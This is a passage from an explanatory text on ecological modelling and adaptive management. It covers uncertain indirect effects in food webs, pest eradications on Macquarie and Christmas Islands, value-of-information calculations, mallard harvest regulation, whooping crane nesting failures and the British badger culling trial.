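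The ecologist Peter Yodzis studied this problem in larger food webs in *The Indeterminacy of Ecological Interactions as Perceived Through Perturbation Experiments* (1988). He used plausible community matrices in which the strength of each interaction was known only to within an order of magnitude, about as precisely as ecologists usually know it. The long-run direction of many effects was highly indeterminate, because a species could increase under one plausible set of strengths and decline under another.

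The small example suggests why. If *d*, *e* and *f* could each lie anywhere in a tenfold range, the largest possible value of *df*/*e* is a thousand times the smallest, so a direct benefit of 0.5 could be much larger or much smaller than *df*/*e*. Larger food webs have many more routes, each with its own product of uncertain numbers.

Yodzis also warned that short-term monitoring does not solve the problem, because indirect effects take longer to appear than direct ones. Suppose *f* is 0.5, time is measured in years, and managers suddenly remove one unit of cats. The bird population starts to rise immediately and is 0.23 units above its starting level after about 1.2 years. The gain then shrinks as the rat population grows. It disappears after about 4.8 years, and the bird population settles 0.10 units below where it began. These figures are invented, but half the datasets in Langhammer and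 colleagues' review of conservation trials were shorter than 4.7 years. In this example, a study of that length would have recorded a success.

The direction of some effects does not depend on how strongly the species interact. Giordano and Altafini prove that in stable networks whose species only benefit one another, as plants and their pollinators do, a sustained increase in one species never lowers another. The proof also covers some networks with harmful links, those in which every route from one species to another has an effect in the same direction. A single predator-prey pair removes the guarantee, because more prey means more predators, which means fewer prey, and food webs contain many such pairs.

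Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2003), in *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, offered a way to judge how far to trust a predicted sign that is neither certain nor completely ambiguous. They count the feedback cycles that contribute to an effect, where each cycle is a route together with the feedback among the species not on it. They then divide the difference between the numbers of positive and negative cycles by the total number of cycles. If all the cycles have the same sign, the result is 1 and the direction is certain. In the model of cats, rats and birds, there is one cycle of each sign, so the result is 0 and we can't tell from the signs alone whether birds gain.

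In a plankton community with five components, one effect had six positive cycles and one negative, so the net count divided by the total was 5/7, or 0.71. Of the 25 possible effects in that community, the direction was certain for eight and completely ambiguous for five. Dambacher and colleagues then built 18 model communities of five or ten components and assigned interaction strengths at random over two orders of magnitude to see how often the predicted sign held. They concluded that a predicted sign is generally dependable when the ratio is 0.5 or above, which requires at least three cycles in one direction for every one in the other.

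Yodzis was right that the direction of many effects is unpredictable, but a modeller can often tell in advance which effects those are. Even an answer of "ambiguous" for a particular bird is useful to a manager, because it identifies the effect that needs monitoring. But the method gives every cycle equal weight, so one very strong link can still overturn a three-to-one majority.

### Macquarie Island as a test

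Qualitative modelling builds on this approach. The modeller decides which species affect which, and whether each effect is positive or negative. They then generate many models that fit this description but differ in how strong the effects are, and sometimes in which doubtful links they include. The prediction is the share of models in which the outcome has a given direction.

Ben Raymond of the Australian Antarctic Division and colleagues applied the method to the plan to remove rabbits, rats and mice from Macquarie Island. The secretariat of ACAP, an international agreement on albatrosses and petrels, reproduces the study's summary in *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* (2011). The models supported removing all three pests together, because removing only one or two generally left native wildlife still suffering. They predicted that tall tussock grass, burrow-nesting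 seabirds and surface-nesting seabirds would recover.

They also pointed to two risks. The first was that redpolls and starlings, two non-native birds, might multiply once the mammals were gone and affect the island's invertebrates and plants. The second was that the mice might survive. Pyper reports in *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight* that the mice survived in nearly half of the scenarios that targeted all three pests. Rats seemed to be keeping mouse numbers down on parts of the island, so killing the rats would make the mice harder to eradicate.

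The tussock and the grey petrels began to recover after the baiting, and the mice died out with the other pests. The two recoveries match the predictions but test them only weakly, because ecologists who used no such model also expected plants to recover once grazing stopped. The outcome for mice neither confirms nor refutes the model. "Nearly half" is a share of simulated scenarios and depends on how the modellers chose the strengths, so it is better read as a warning than as a probability. The managers did not test the most useful prediction, that removing one or two pests would not be enough, because they had already set out to remove all three together.

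Travers and Shaw (2021), in *How rabbit eradication has impacted the brown skua population on Macquarie Island*, explain that the island's brown skuas, large gull-like birds at the top of the food web, declined after losing the rabbits that had been a major part of their diet for over a century. More than 500 skuas also died from eating poisoned rabbit carcasses, according to TSR Hub's *How the brown skua, a top native predator, is responding*. Travers, Lea and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bottom-up effect of eradications* that planners of eradications had long assumed neither problem mattered much to native top predators, though hardly anyone had measured the effects. Travers and Shaw still judge that the eradications brought major benefits overall.

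A model has to represent the two kinds of harm to skuas differently. The loss of prey is an ordinary indirect effect, which passes through a link in the community matrix. The poisoning came from the method of removal, so in the formula Δ = −*A*⁻¹*u* it belongs in *u* as a direct effect on skuas, alongside the effect on rabbits. Even with a perfect food web, a modeller would get the effect on skuas wrong by entering the action only as a reduction in rabbits and leaving out the poison dropped from helicopters.

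### A prediction checked species by species

Gatun Lake in Panama allows a fuller comparison of predictions with outcomes. After people introduced the peacock bass, a predatory fish, ecologists recorded what happened to the rest of the food web. In *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues (2013) later used a version of the same inverse-matrix formula to calculate the expected changes. They had no measured interaction strengths for the lake, so they estimated them from simple rules about body size.

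The model predicted the direction of change correctly for nine of the twelve groups of species, but most of those nine changes were easy to guess, such as a decline in the fish that the bass eats. Its three errors were in the surprising cases, where a manager would most have needed it. It predicted that black terns would benefit from the decline of their competitors and that a group of small fish including the sailfin molly would benefit in a similar way, but both declined. It also predicted a decrease in the blackbelt cichlid, which increased. Aufderheide and colleagues think rough estimates of interaction strength probably caused these errors, and suggest that measuring a few influential species well, especially long-lived top predators with broad diets, would improve predictions more than measuring everything equally.

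### What agreement between models is worth

Another method, ensemble ecosystem modelling, also draws interaction strengths at random, but the modeller keeps only the sets under which all the species can coexist and the community returns to balance after a small disturbance (Vollert, Drovandi and Adams, 2024, *Unlocking ensemble ecosystem modelling for large and complex networks*). Modellers reason that the species in a real ecosystem coexist, so a model in which half of them die out must be wrong. For one ecosystem of 15 species, fewer than one random set in a million passed. Vollert and colleagues found a faster way to search, which cut the time for one case from 108 days to six hours.

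The filter replaces data that managers don't have with an assumption that may be false. An island where rabbits have been increasing for years is not in balance, and its species may not be able to coexist indefinitely.

More models of the same kind can't fix an error they all contain. Guan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Model Ensembles in Ecosystem Modeling*, show this by splitting the error of an averaged prediction into parts. Suppose *n* models have random errors of equal variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

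ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*

If each model's error has variance σ² and the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging ten models reduces the variance to 0.55σ², and no number of models can bring it below 0.5σ². Averaging also doesn't remove any bias the models share. A thousand models drawn from one diagram of a food web all omit whatever the diagram omits, so if 95% of them predict that birds will benefit, the actual probability may be well below 95%.

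### How many rats is a cat worth?

Cats and rats on Christmas Island both prey on the red-tailed tropicbird, and managers had started removing cats first. Earlier studies, including the qualitative model of Buckley, Han and colleagues (2022) in *Predicting the ecosystem-wide impacts of eradication with limited information*, had tried to predict how the whole system would respond. *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control* needs fewer numbers because it instead examines how large an increase in rats would cancel the benefit of removing a cat.

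The condition from the worked example, *c* > *df*/*e*, is equivalent to *f*/*e* < *c*/*d*. The left side is the number of extra rats that appear for each cat removed, which is very hard to predict. The right side is the number of rats that do as much harm as one cat, which depends only on what the two animals eat. The Christmas Island model estimates only the right side, so managers have to find the left side by counting rats.

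The modellers used the daily energy needs of cats and rats, and the share of that energy that comes from adult birds, chicks and eggs, to calculate how many of each the predators eat in a breeding season. They then compared the number of young birds that survive to breed with the number of adults lost. They estimated that one cat has the same effect on the tropicbird population as about 77 rats, with a 95% range of 30 to 174. If rats increase by fewer than 77 for each cat removed, the tropicbirds are more likely than not to gain. A cautious manager could use 30 as the limit.

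The model's inputs are rough. The modellers used data from the Galápagos for the share of birds in the cats' diet and data from an island off New Zealand for the rats' diet. No one had an estimate of how much rats prefer eggs to chicks, so the modellers assumed that rats eat twice as much egg as chick. For most inputs without a known range, they assumed an error of about 20%.

Even so, the model estimates the exchange rate between cats and rats much more precisely than the number of predators the birds can withstand. Without any cats, about 1,607 rats would stop the tropicbird population from sustaining itself, but that estimate ranges from 103 to 5,910, or 57-fold. The range for the exchange rate is about sixfold. A manager who needs to know only whether removing cats helps or harms the birds can use the exchange rate.

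### Can models learn the strengths from data?

If modellers can't measure interaction strengths directly, they can try to infer them from records of how populations rose and fell. Adams, Sisson and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Informing management decisions for ecological networks*, using 1,000 simulated ecosystems of two to nine species. They gave a model 20 years of imperfect counts and used it to predict whether, after ten years, eradicating one predator would leave each of the other species more or less abundant than doing nothing would.

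The predicted population sizes were often very uncertain, but the predicted direction was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This held even when the counts came only every four years with a 40% error. When the modellers assumed some links that did not exist, accuracy fell but stayed above 65%.

This was close to a best case. The simulated ecosystems had no random disturbances and followed the same equations as the models fitted to them, whereas no model's equations describe a real ecosystem exactly.

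Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, therefore used records from 110 living laboratory microcosms, small sealed communities of three to five species of single-celled pond organisms. Another team had kept the microcosms under constant conditions for 19 days and counted every species daily by video, which produced better data than any conservation manager has.

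They fitted the Lotka–Volterra equations, the most widely used description of interacting populations:

(1/*nᵢ*) d*nᵢ*/d*t* = *rᵢ* + Σⱼ *aᵢⱼnⱼ*

The left side is the growth of species *i* per individual. On the right, *rᵢ* is its growth rate when alone, and *aᵢⱼ* is the effect that each individual of species *j* has on it. The model needs 15 numbers for three species and 35 for five, including the starting populations. For each microcosm, Botelho and colleagues kept 500 sets of numbers that fitted the records about equally well.

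They then made three tests:

- **Forecasting.** They fitted models to the first 18 days and predicted the 19th. A forecast passed if it came within 25% of the true count for every species in the microcosm. Not one of the 50 best models for any microcosm passed. Simply assuming that nothing would change between day 18 and day 19 did about as well as the models.
- **Response to an intervention.** They simulated a sustained reduction in one species and looked at the others three days later. They called a prediction unambiguous if at least 85% of the 500 models agreed on the direction. For 91% of the simulated interventions, the models did not agree that well.
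- **Who affects whom.** The models agreed on the type of relationship between two species, such as competition or predation, in fewer than 1% of cases.

The forecasting result is the most damaging because it compares the models with what happened. The second test is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Nobody reduced a species in an actual microcosm, so the 91% measures how often the models disagreed, not how often most of them were wrong. If 75% of the models predict an increase, the prediction fails the 85% rule but may still be worth acting on. The same method could therefore have both the 70% accuracy that Adams and colleagues found in simulations and the 91% ambiguity found in the microcosms.

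The microcosm models also had to estimate from the counts alone whether each species helped or harmed each of the others, whereas a manager on an island already knows that cats eat rats. However, Botelho and colleagues argue that models that specify the direction of each interaction but not its strength are usually too ambiguous as well, which is the problem Yodzis described.

A version of the study appeared in *Ecology Letters* in 2025, and Woodstock and Harris (2025) objected to it in the same journal, in *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*. Both work in Miami on marine ecosystems, Harris for the US government's fisheries science service. They mainly object that a test of one simple kind of model can't support a title that seems to condemn all ecosystem models. The equations in the tested kind assume that a predator eats in strict proportion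 to the amount of prey. Real predators get full, need time to handle each catch and can't reach prey that hides. These limits dampen the swings in a food web, and the models used in fisheries include them.

Woodstock and Harris add that modellers now have automated methods that penalise overfitting, which is when a model matches the quirks of past data so closely that it predicts the future poorly. They also cite models that passed formal review by independent experts and helped to set catch limits, including one for forage fish off the US Atlantic coast. These examples show that agencies trust some ecosystem models. But a model can pass review and still be wrong about an intervention, and they don't report how often the predicted directions came true.

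In their answer, Botelho, Jeynes-Smith and colleagues (2025, *Calibrated Ecosystem Models Cannot Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*) narrow the claim. They say they showed only that models of several interacting species can fit excellent data and still fail. They did not, and could not, show that all ecosystem models are unreliable. They had already tried a penalty for overfitting, a more non-linear version of the equations, another way of choosing between models and another measure of fit, but none of these helped. They doubt that adding the missing feedbacks would help either, because each would add more numbers to estimate from the same data. But they had not tried those feedbacks, and they accept that the wrong equations may have caused the failure.

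That leaves the dispute partly open, but an experiment could help settle it. Researchers could reduce the population of one species in half of a set of microcosms, leave the others alone, and see whether simple or realistic models more often predict the direction of the difference.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both say that forecasting ecosystems is difficult, and that modellers should test their models against real observations instead of relying on a good fit or on simulated data. Neither would have managers act on a model's prediction without checking the results afterwards. Woodstock and Harris write that no model can replace careful adaptive management, in which managers treat each action as a test and adjust to the results. Botelho and colleagues suggest borrowing from financial forecasting, where people who cannot predict a market focus on limiting their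 losses and keeping their options open.

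## Can managers learn the direction of an effect while acting?

Adaptive management means acting before anyone knows which model of a system is right, and using the results to find out. It grew out of fisheries science in the 1970s, largely through the work of the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters. Many agencies monitor their projects and adjust them as they go, but Johnson and Pine's *Governing for Learning* uses a stricter definition of adaptive management. Managers must also write down rival explanations of how the system works, choose actions that can tell the explanations apart, and be free to change course afterwards.

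### One cycle, step by step

Suppose an agency looks after ten similar islands where cats prey on a seabird. Removing the cats is the action from the earlier worked example, which gains 10 or loses 12. The units are now breeding pairs on each island, and leaving the cats alone scores zero. The agency would go through eight steps:

1. State the objective. The agency wants as many breeding pairs as possible across the ten islands.
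2. Write down the rival models. In one, rats stay scarce after the cats are gone and each island gains 10 pairs. In the other, rats multiply and each island loses 12.
3. Weight the models. Staff give the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4.
4. Choose an action. They remove the cats from one island, where the expected gain is 1.2 pairs.
5. Predict. Before the results come in, they work out that the chance of poor chick survival is 20% under the first model and 80% under the second.
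6. Monitor. They count the chicks, and survival is poor.
7. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by the probability of the result under that model and then rescales so that the weights add up to 1. The products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the new weights are 0.27 and 0.73.
8. Choose again. Removing cats from another island now has an expected value of −6.0, so the agency leaves them there, or looks for a way to remove the rats first.

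If chick survival had been good, the weight on the first model would have risen to 0.86 and the expected value on the next island to +6.9. The weights change only because the two models give different probabilities of poor survival. If poor survival had been equally likely under both, the agency would have learned nothing from the count about which model was right, however carefully staff counted.

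### What is a trial worth?

The value of information is how much the expected result improves if one learns something before deciding. For perfect information, Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011), in *Which uncertainty?*, give the standard formula:

EVPI = E*ₛ*[max*ₐ* *U*(*a*, *s*)] − max*ₐ* E*ₛ*[*U*(*a*, *s*)]

*U*(*a*, *s*) is the value of taking action *a* when model *s* is true, and E*ₛ* is the weighted average over the models. The first term is the average result for someone who learns which model is true and then picks the best action. The second is the average result for someone who has to pick an action before learning which model is true.

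An agency that knew the sign would remove the cats on islands where that gains 10 pairs and leave them where it would lose 12. Its average result would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 pairs per island. Without that knowledge, its best average is 1.2 pairs. Knowing the sign for certain therefore adds 4.8 pairs per island, four times the expected gain from removing the cats without knowing it.

Real trials can give wrong results. Suppose a trial is right 80% of the time, and the agency acts only if the result is favourable. The probability that removal is beneficial and the trial favours it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The probability that removal is harmful and the trial still favours it is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The expected value is therefore 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 12 = 3.84, which is 2.64 more than that of removal without a trial.

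| Accuracy of the trial | Expected value per island | Worth of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | 1.20 | – |
| 55% | 1.20 | 0 |
| 70% | 2.76 | 1.56 |
| 80% | 3.84 | 2.64 |
| 100% | 6.00 | 4.80 |

A trial that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because the expected value would stay slightly above zero even after an unfavourable result, and the agency would remove the cats anyway. Information has value only if it could change the decision, so it is worth most when the sign is in doubt. Perfect knowledge would be worth only 0.4 pairs if the possible loss were 1 pair instead of 12, and nothing if both outcomes were gains.

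People who disagree about the probability of success can sometimes still agree to run a trial. The two advisers in the earlier example put that probability at 0.6 and 0.5, and so disagreed about whether to act. But the 80% trial is worth 2.64 to the first and 2.80 to the second, so they should readily agree to run it. They would then also agree on what to do next, because either result would put both of their estimates on the same side of the break-even point.

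### Passive and active learning

A passive adaptive manager does what looks best on current evidence and learns from the results. An active one chooses some actions partly to learn from them, often trying several treatments side by side. Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai (2006), in *Deconstructing Adaptive Management*, expect the active form to produce testable results sooner, but at a higher cost and sometimes with more risk to sensitive species. They find that the passive form often becomes trial and error, with vague hypotheses and patchy monitoring.

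For the adviser who puts the odds at 0.5, removing cats has an expected value of −1.0. Under passive learning, this adviser would leave the cats on all ten islands and never discover whether that was a mistake. An active manager with the same beliefs would remove the cats from one island, accept the expected loss of 1.0 there, and gain an expected 2.8 on each of the other nine, for a total of +24.2 pairs, compared with zero for doing nothing. Trying an action that is expected to do slight harm can therefore be reasonable if the result will guide enough later decisions.

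That figure depends on assumptions that favour the experiment. The islands must be alike, the damage must stay on the first one, and the birds elsewhere must be able to wait for the trial to finish. The trial must also run long enough to give a reliable result. In the previous section's model of cats, rats and birds, a two-year trial would have shown the wrong direction of effect.

### Mallards and hunters

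The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has used adaptive management to regulate duck hunting since 1995. Its programme for mallards that breed in the middle of North America has a measurable objective, which is to maximise the total long-term harvest, and that requires the population to survive. Each year the agency chooses mainly among restrictive, moderate and liberal seasons, which differ in length and in how many ducks a hunter may shoot per day. It gets its data from aircraft surveys, leg bands and questionnaires to hunters.

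The agency began with four models, one for each combination of answers to two questions. The first was whether hunting deaths add to other deaths or are offset because fewer ducks die of other causes. If they add to other deaths, a longer season leaves fewer ducks the next spring; if they are fully offset, it may make no difference. The second was whether breeding success falls strongly or weakly as the population becomes more crowded.

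All four models had equal weight in 1995. The weights for 2007 and 2019 come from later U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reports.

| Hypothesis | 1995 | 2007 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting deaths add to other deaths | 50% | 60% | 72% |
| Crowding reduces breeding only weakly | 50% | 90% | over 99% |

The programme nearly settled the question about crowding but produced little evidence about hunting. The probability of one answer about hunting moved from 50% to 72%, which means that 24 years of data favoured that answer by about 2.6 to 1. In the island example, a single trial favoured one model by 4 to 1.

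One likely reason is that the programme is passive. Each year the agency picks the season that scores best under its models, and it chose or recommended the liberal season every year from 2021 to 2025. Hunters take about 11% of adult males in such a season. When the treatment hardly changes, its effect is hard to learn from the data. An active programme would have varied the seasons more, with some loss to hunters or ducks. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on whether the answer would have changed the regulations. If a liberal season was the best choice under all four models, the slow learning did very little harm.

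The weights also measure only how well each model predicts relative to the others. All four models underpredicted the change in the population from 1998 to 1999, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service thought they may all have lacked some important factor. The Service also warns that a model can predict well for reasons that have little to do with the hypothesis behind it. So "over 99%" means that the models with weak crowding effects predicted far better than the others in this set, but not that they are almost certainly true.

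Learning also depends on uninterrupted monitoring. The pandemic stopped the main survey in 2020 and 2021, so the agency could not update the weights, and it set seasons from predicted populations instead. By the 2024 season, it was using a single integrated population model for these mallards, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management Hunting Season Report 2024*. The new model replaces a choice between two extreme answers about hunting deaths with an estimate of how strongly survival depends on the harvest, along with the uncertainty in that estimate. This is usually a better approach, since the truth may well lie between the extremes.

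The programme has not ended the public argument over hunting rules. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) puts the 2024 population at 6.61 million, near the bottom of its range since 1992 (6.2 to 11.9 million). Some people blame the hunting rules for the low numbers. In 2026, scientists taking part in Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook Mallards Are Down Habitat Is Hope* blamed drought and wetland loss, and expected liberal seasons to continue.

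The managers' doubts about their objective may matter more. Johnson and Pine report that the managers came to see the size of the harvest as a poor measure of what hunters valued, which was taking part and enjoying the hunt. Updating the population models would not have revealed this, because the objective was fixed in every model.

In 2026 the government changed the programme's paperwork. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service used to publish at least four rulemaking documents a year, and from 2018 to 2025 it finished an average of seven days before the season opened. Under its *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), it will issue a memorandum every three years, or sooner if its decision rules require a change. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026) confirmed in August that the agency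 will keep evaluating biological data under the new system.

### Why the cranes' nests failed

In 2001, conservationists began to re-establish a migratory population of whooping cranes in eastern North America. Keepers in crane costumes raised the chicks, and many of the birds learned their migration route by following ultralight aircraft. The adults survived well, but most pairs abandoned their eggs. By spring 2009 the cranes had laid eggs in 41 nests. Three of those nests produced chicks, and only one chick lived long enough to fly.

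Runge and colleagues brought crane experts together at the Necedah refuge in Wisconsin, where the birds nested, to decide what to try and what to find out. The experts listed 34 possible explanations, kept eight and weighted them. Ten experts then predicted how well each of seven strategies would work under each explanation. The analysts combined the predictions for breeding, survival, body condition and the number of pairs into a score from 0 to 1, with breeding counting for about 60%.

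Restoring meadows to provide more food had the highest expected score, at 0.590, compared with 0.106 for carrying on as before. If the refuge could first learn which explanation was true, the expected score would be 0.707. Perfect information was therefore worth 0.117, an improvement of about 20%. The last column below shows how much the refuge would gain under each explanation by using the best strategy instead of restoring meadows, calculated from the experts' scores.

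| Explanation | Weight | Best strategy if true | Gain over meadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies drive cranes off their nests | 29.1% | Stop salvaging eggs | 0.216 |
| Too little food at the refuge | 22.8% | Restore meadows | 0 |
| Costume-rearing left cranes poorly attached to nests | 11.9% | Keep people away | 0.056 |
| People disturb the nests | 10.0% | Swap eggs | 0.377 |
| The cranes are too young | 9.4% | Restore meadows | 0 |
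| Too little food at the refuge and elsewhere | 6.6% | Restore meadows | 0 |
| Too little food in winter or on migration | 5.9% | Restore meadows | 0 |
| Biologists salvage eggs that cranes have not abandoned | 4.4% | Swap eggs | 0.226 |

The 0.117 is the sum of each gain multiplied by its weight. The black-fly explanation accounts for 54% of it and human disturbance for 32%. A shortage of food at the refuge had the second-highest weight, but testing for it was worth almost nothing because restoring meadows was the best choice whether or not food was short. A research programme that pursued only the most likely explanations would have wasted money testing this one.

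Restoring meadows also scored better than carrying on as before under all eight explanations, so the experts' figures left no doubt about the sign of its effect. But if the cranes were merely too young, killing the flies, swapping eggs, stopping the salvage of eggs or keeping people away would each have done worse than waiting.

However, biologists would learn little about why the nests had failed by restoring meadows. Stopping egg salvage and swapping eggs for ones closer to hatching would probably be more informative. Biologists would learn the most by killing flies, but only if they could measure the response very precisely. Since the best action was not among the most informative, Runge and colleagues recommended active management, in which the refuge would try the informative strategies for a few seasons before settling on one.

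The analysis depends on the experts' guesses, and some look odd. The experts predicted that if flies were the problem, stopping egg salvage would work better than killing the flies. Runge and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been tired or misunderstood one another. If this prediction was a mistake and killing flies (which scored 0.425) was the best response, settling the black-fly question would be worth about 0.015 instead of 0.063. Human disturbance would be the better question to study.

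The true explanation may not be among the eight, or even among the 34. Runge and colleagues accept that no formula gives the value of learning about a possibility nobody has thought of.

### An experiment that revealed harm

British cattle farmers lose many animals to bovine tuberculosis each year. Badgers also carry the disease, and governments had killed them since the 1970s to try to protect cattle. In 1998 an independent scientific panel began the Randomised Badger Culling Trial to find out whether this worked. It chose thirty areas of about 100 km² each, in parts of England where many cattle had the disease, and grouped them in threes. In each group, one area had proactive culling, with repeated culls on all the land that teams could enter. Another had reactive culling, in which teams killed badgers only on and around farms with a recent outbreak. The third had no culling.

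In 2003 Christl Donnelly and other scientists on the panel reported in *Nature* that outbreaks in cattle were 27% more common in the reactive areas than in the areas without culling. Reactive culling had seemed the more measured policy because it targeted places with a known problem and killed fewer badgers. The government ended it that November. The estimate was imprecise, and on the more cautious calculation its 95% interval just included no effect. Critics argued that the culls had been too few and too recent to have caused such a rise. But ministers had wanted evidence that the policy reduced disease, and the best evidence they had suggested that it increased disease.

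Donnelly and her colleagues reported in 2006 that proactive culling had opposite effects inside and outside the culled areas. Outbreaks fell by 19% inside them and rose by 29% on land up to 2 km outside. The usual explanation is that culling breaks up the badgers' territories, so survivors roam further and infect more badgers and cattle. Few badgers remain to do this in the middle of a large culled area, but many remain around its edge, and the small patches culled reactively are mostly edge.

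If both percentages hold at every scale, the sign of the total effect depends on the size of the cull. In a circular area of 100 km² that would have had 100 outbreaks without culling, the cull prevents 19. The 2 km ring around the circle covers about 83 km², so with the same density of disease it would have had 83 outbreaks. The cull adds 24 there, for a net increase of five. For a circle of 300 km², the cull prevents 57 outbreaks and adds 39, for a net reduction of 18. The break-even size is about 150 km².

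In its final report in 2007, the panel concluded that culling could not meaningfully help control the disease in cattle. The government nevertheless began new culls in 2013, at first requiring areas of at least 150 km². Opponents of culling and supporters of larger culls could thus both cite the same trial.

Scientists still disagree about what proactive culling did. In *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle* (2024), Paul Torgerson and colleagues reanalysed the data and found no good evidence of an effect. They objected to how the original analysis allowed for the number of herds in each area and the time those herds were at risk, and argued that its model was too complicated for the data. Cathal Mills, Rosie Woodroffe and Donnelly replied the same year with a two-part re-evaluation in *Royal Society Open Science*. They tried a range of statistical methods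 and again found a reduction in cattle tuberculosis inside the culled areas and an increase outside. Torgerson and colleagues have since defended their conclusion.

The comparison inside the culled areas rests on only twenty places, ten with culling and ten without, while the original model had about thirteen adjustable numbers, so reasonable modelling choices can greatly affect the result. The 19% figure is therefore less secure than its long use in policy suggests, although the agreement among the methods that Mills and colleagues tried counts in its favour. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Woodroffe and Donnelly sat on the panel that ran the trial and one of Torgerson's co-authors, Tom Langton, has challenged culling in court.

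The dispute is about proactive culling, so it does not directly affect the result that ended reactive culling. But the trial had thirty areas, random assignment and several years of data, which few conservation managers will ever have, and these were still not enough to settle the direction of proactive culling's effect.

### How often do managers do this?

Most projects that people call adaptive never test anything. Gregory and colleagues cite Walters's 1997 count of 25 major planning exercises in which he had taken part. Seven led to experiments on a suitable scale, and only two of those had a sound statistical design. The other 18 disappeared or became stuck in endless refinement of their models.

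Ten years later, in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters reviewed more than 100 attempts. Most had failed in that no one ever carried out an experimental programme, and the few programmes that began had serious monitoring problems. He blamed a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading one.

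In *Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013), Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer searched the scientific literature more systematically. Of 1,336 articles, 61 claimed to put adaptive management into practice. They described 54 separate projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data. Even those 13 varied in whether they used an explicit model or compared different actions. Some agencies may have learned from their work without publishing the results, so the search probably missed some cases.

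These counts show that managers seldom use the method fully, though they don't measure how well it works when managers do. Such limited use is a serious drawback because the method's benefits come only after years of effort. A plan to "act now and adapt later" deserves little credit for its promise to adapt unless someone has already funded the monitoring and agreed on what would change in response to the results.

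### When to use it

Gregory and colleagues think the main trouble is that people apply the method to unsuitable problems. Senior managers like it because it lets them put off hard decisions, while scientists like it because it lets them run experiments, sometimes with little regard for the cost to anyone else. As a filter, they propose fifteen questions in four groups. Some of the most demanding are these:

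| Topic | Questions to ask first |
|---|---|
| Scale in space and time | Will results arrive in time for the decision? Could managers test a small part of the problem first? |
| Uncertainty | Does the design focus on uncertainties that could change the decision? How will managers handle surprises? |
| Costs, benefits and risks | Does the plan serve everyone's goals, or only the scientists'? Can stopping rules limit the damage from a failure? |
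| Support | Do managers have the freedom to change course? Would the experiment require a trade-off that some people consider taboo? |

The wait for results rules out more experiments than one might expect. Analysts usually count later benefits for less, and Gregory and colleagues give 3–6% a year as a typical discount rate. At 5%, a benefit that arrives in 20 years counts for 38% of its full value. Droughts, new diseases and changes of government also have more time to confuse the results of a slow experiment.

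Stopping rules are conditions, set in advance, under which managers will halt or reverse an action. They are especially useful when the sign of an effect is uncertain, because people who have spent years on a project can usually find a reason to continue it for another season. Agreeing on the threshold beforehand also reassures opponents that a failed trial will end.

Johnson and Pine set a similar test of seven questions, and recommend another method if any answer is no. The decision must recur, so that there is a later choice to improve. The manager must have legal authority and considerable control over what happens. Scientists must be able to build plausible models, and the people affected must be willing to compromise on objectives. Johnson and Pine also exclude "deep" uncertainty, by which they mean not knowing what one does not know.

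That is narrower than the usual meaning of the term, and adaptive management can help in some cases where experts merely disagree about which model is right. Each side can add its model to the set being compared, and managers can then reweight the models as results come in, as the mallard programme did with two opposing views of hunting. This cannot help when the right model is missing from the set.

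Walters named reluctant decision-makers as one cause of failure, and Johnson and Pine explain the reluctance as a sensible response to incentives. Agencies reward consistency and correct procedure. An official who writes down a prediction creates a record that critics can use if it proves wrong. It is safer to promise to be "adaptive" without naming any hypotheses, and more training in statistics would not change that.

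They recommend stable funding for monitoring, public access to models and data, and performance reviews that reward people for revising a decision when new evidence counts against it. They also want interest groups to help set objectives but not make the decision, scientists to predict consequences without recommending a policy, and one identifiable authority to make the decision and be accountable for it. On the Missouri River, a committee authorised by Congress brought many groups into planning for endangered species, but some of these groups still worked outside the committee to block actions they disliked.

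Johnson and Pine argue from experience and do not test whether agencies with these features learn more than others. Their main example of success is the mallard programme, which regulates hunting of a common bird using an annual survey, a small set of options and a yearly decision. They concede that even there, managers have not reformed the separate institutions that handle hunting and habitat, although a 2012 plan called for the two to work together.

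## When should an action be reversible, and when is waiting worse?

A trial is useful only if managers still have a choice to make when the results come in. The agency with ten islands can remove the cats from one and leave them on the other nine, but an agency that releases a new insect on a continent may get only one decision. When the sign of an action is uncertain, it can be worth accepting some loss to keep the action reversible, or postponing it until someone knows more. How much this is worth depends on what reversing the action would achieve and what might be lost during the delay.

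### Stopping, removing and restoring

People may call an action reversible because they can stop doing it, because they can remove what they added, or because the system will return to its earlier state. An action can be reversible in one of these ways but not the others. The scientists who released cane toads in Queensland could have stopped releasing them at any time, but no one has managed to remove the toads. On Macquarie Island, people eventually removed the cats, rabbits, rats and mice. The tussock grass began to grow back, but the two land birds that the cats had probably helped drive to extinction could not return.

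Stopping an action is usually easier to promise than removing what it introduced or restoring the earlier state, but the lasting harm depends mainly on whether that state returns. Undoing an action can also be a poor remedy when the action removed something. Returning cats to Macquarie would have endangered the seabirds again. Managers instead dealt with the rabbits through another intervention, which had its own side effects, including the poisoned skuas.

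### Systems that do not go back

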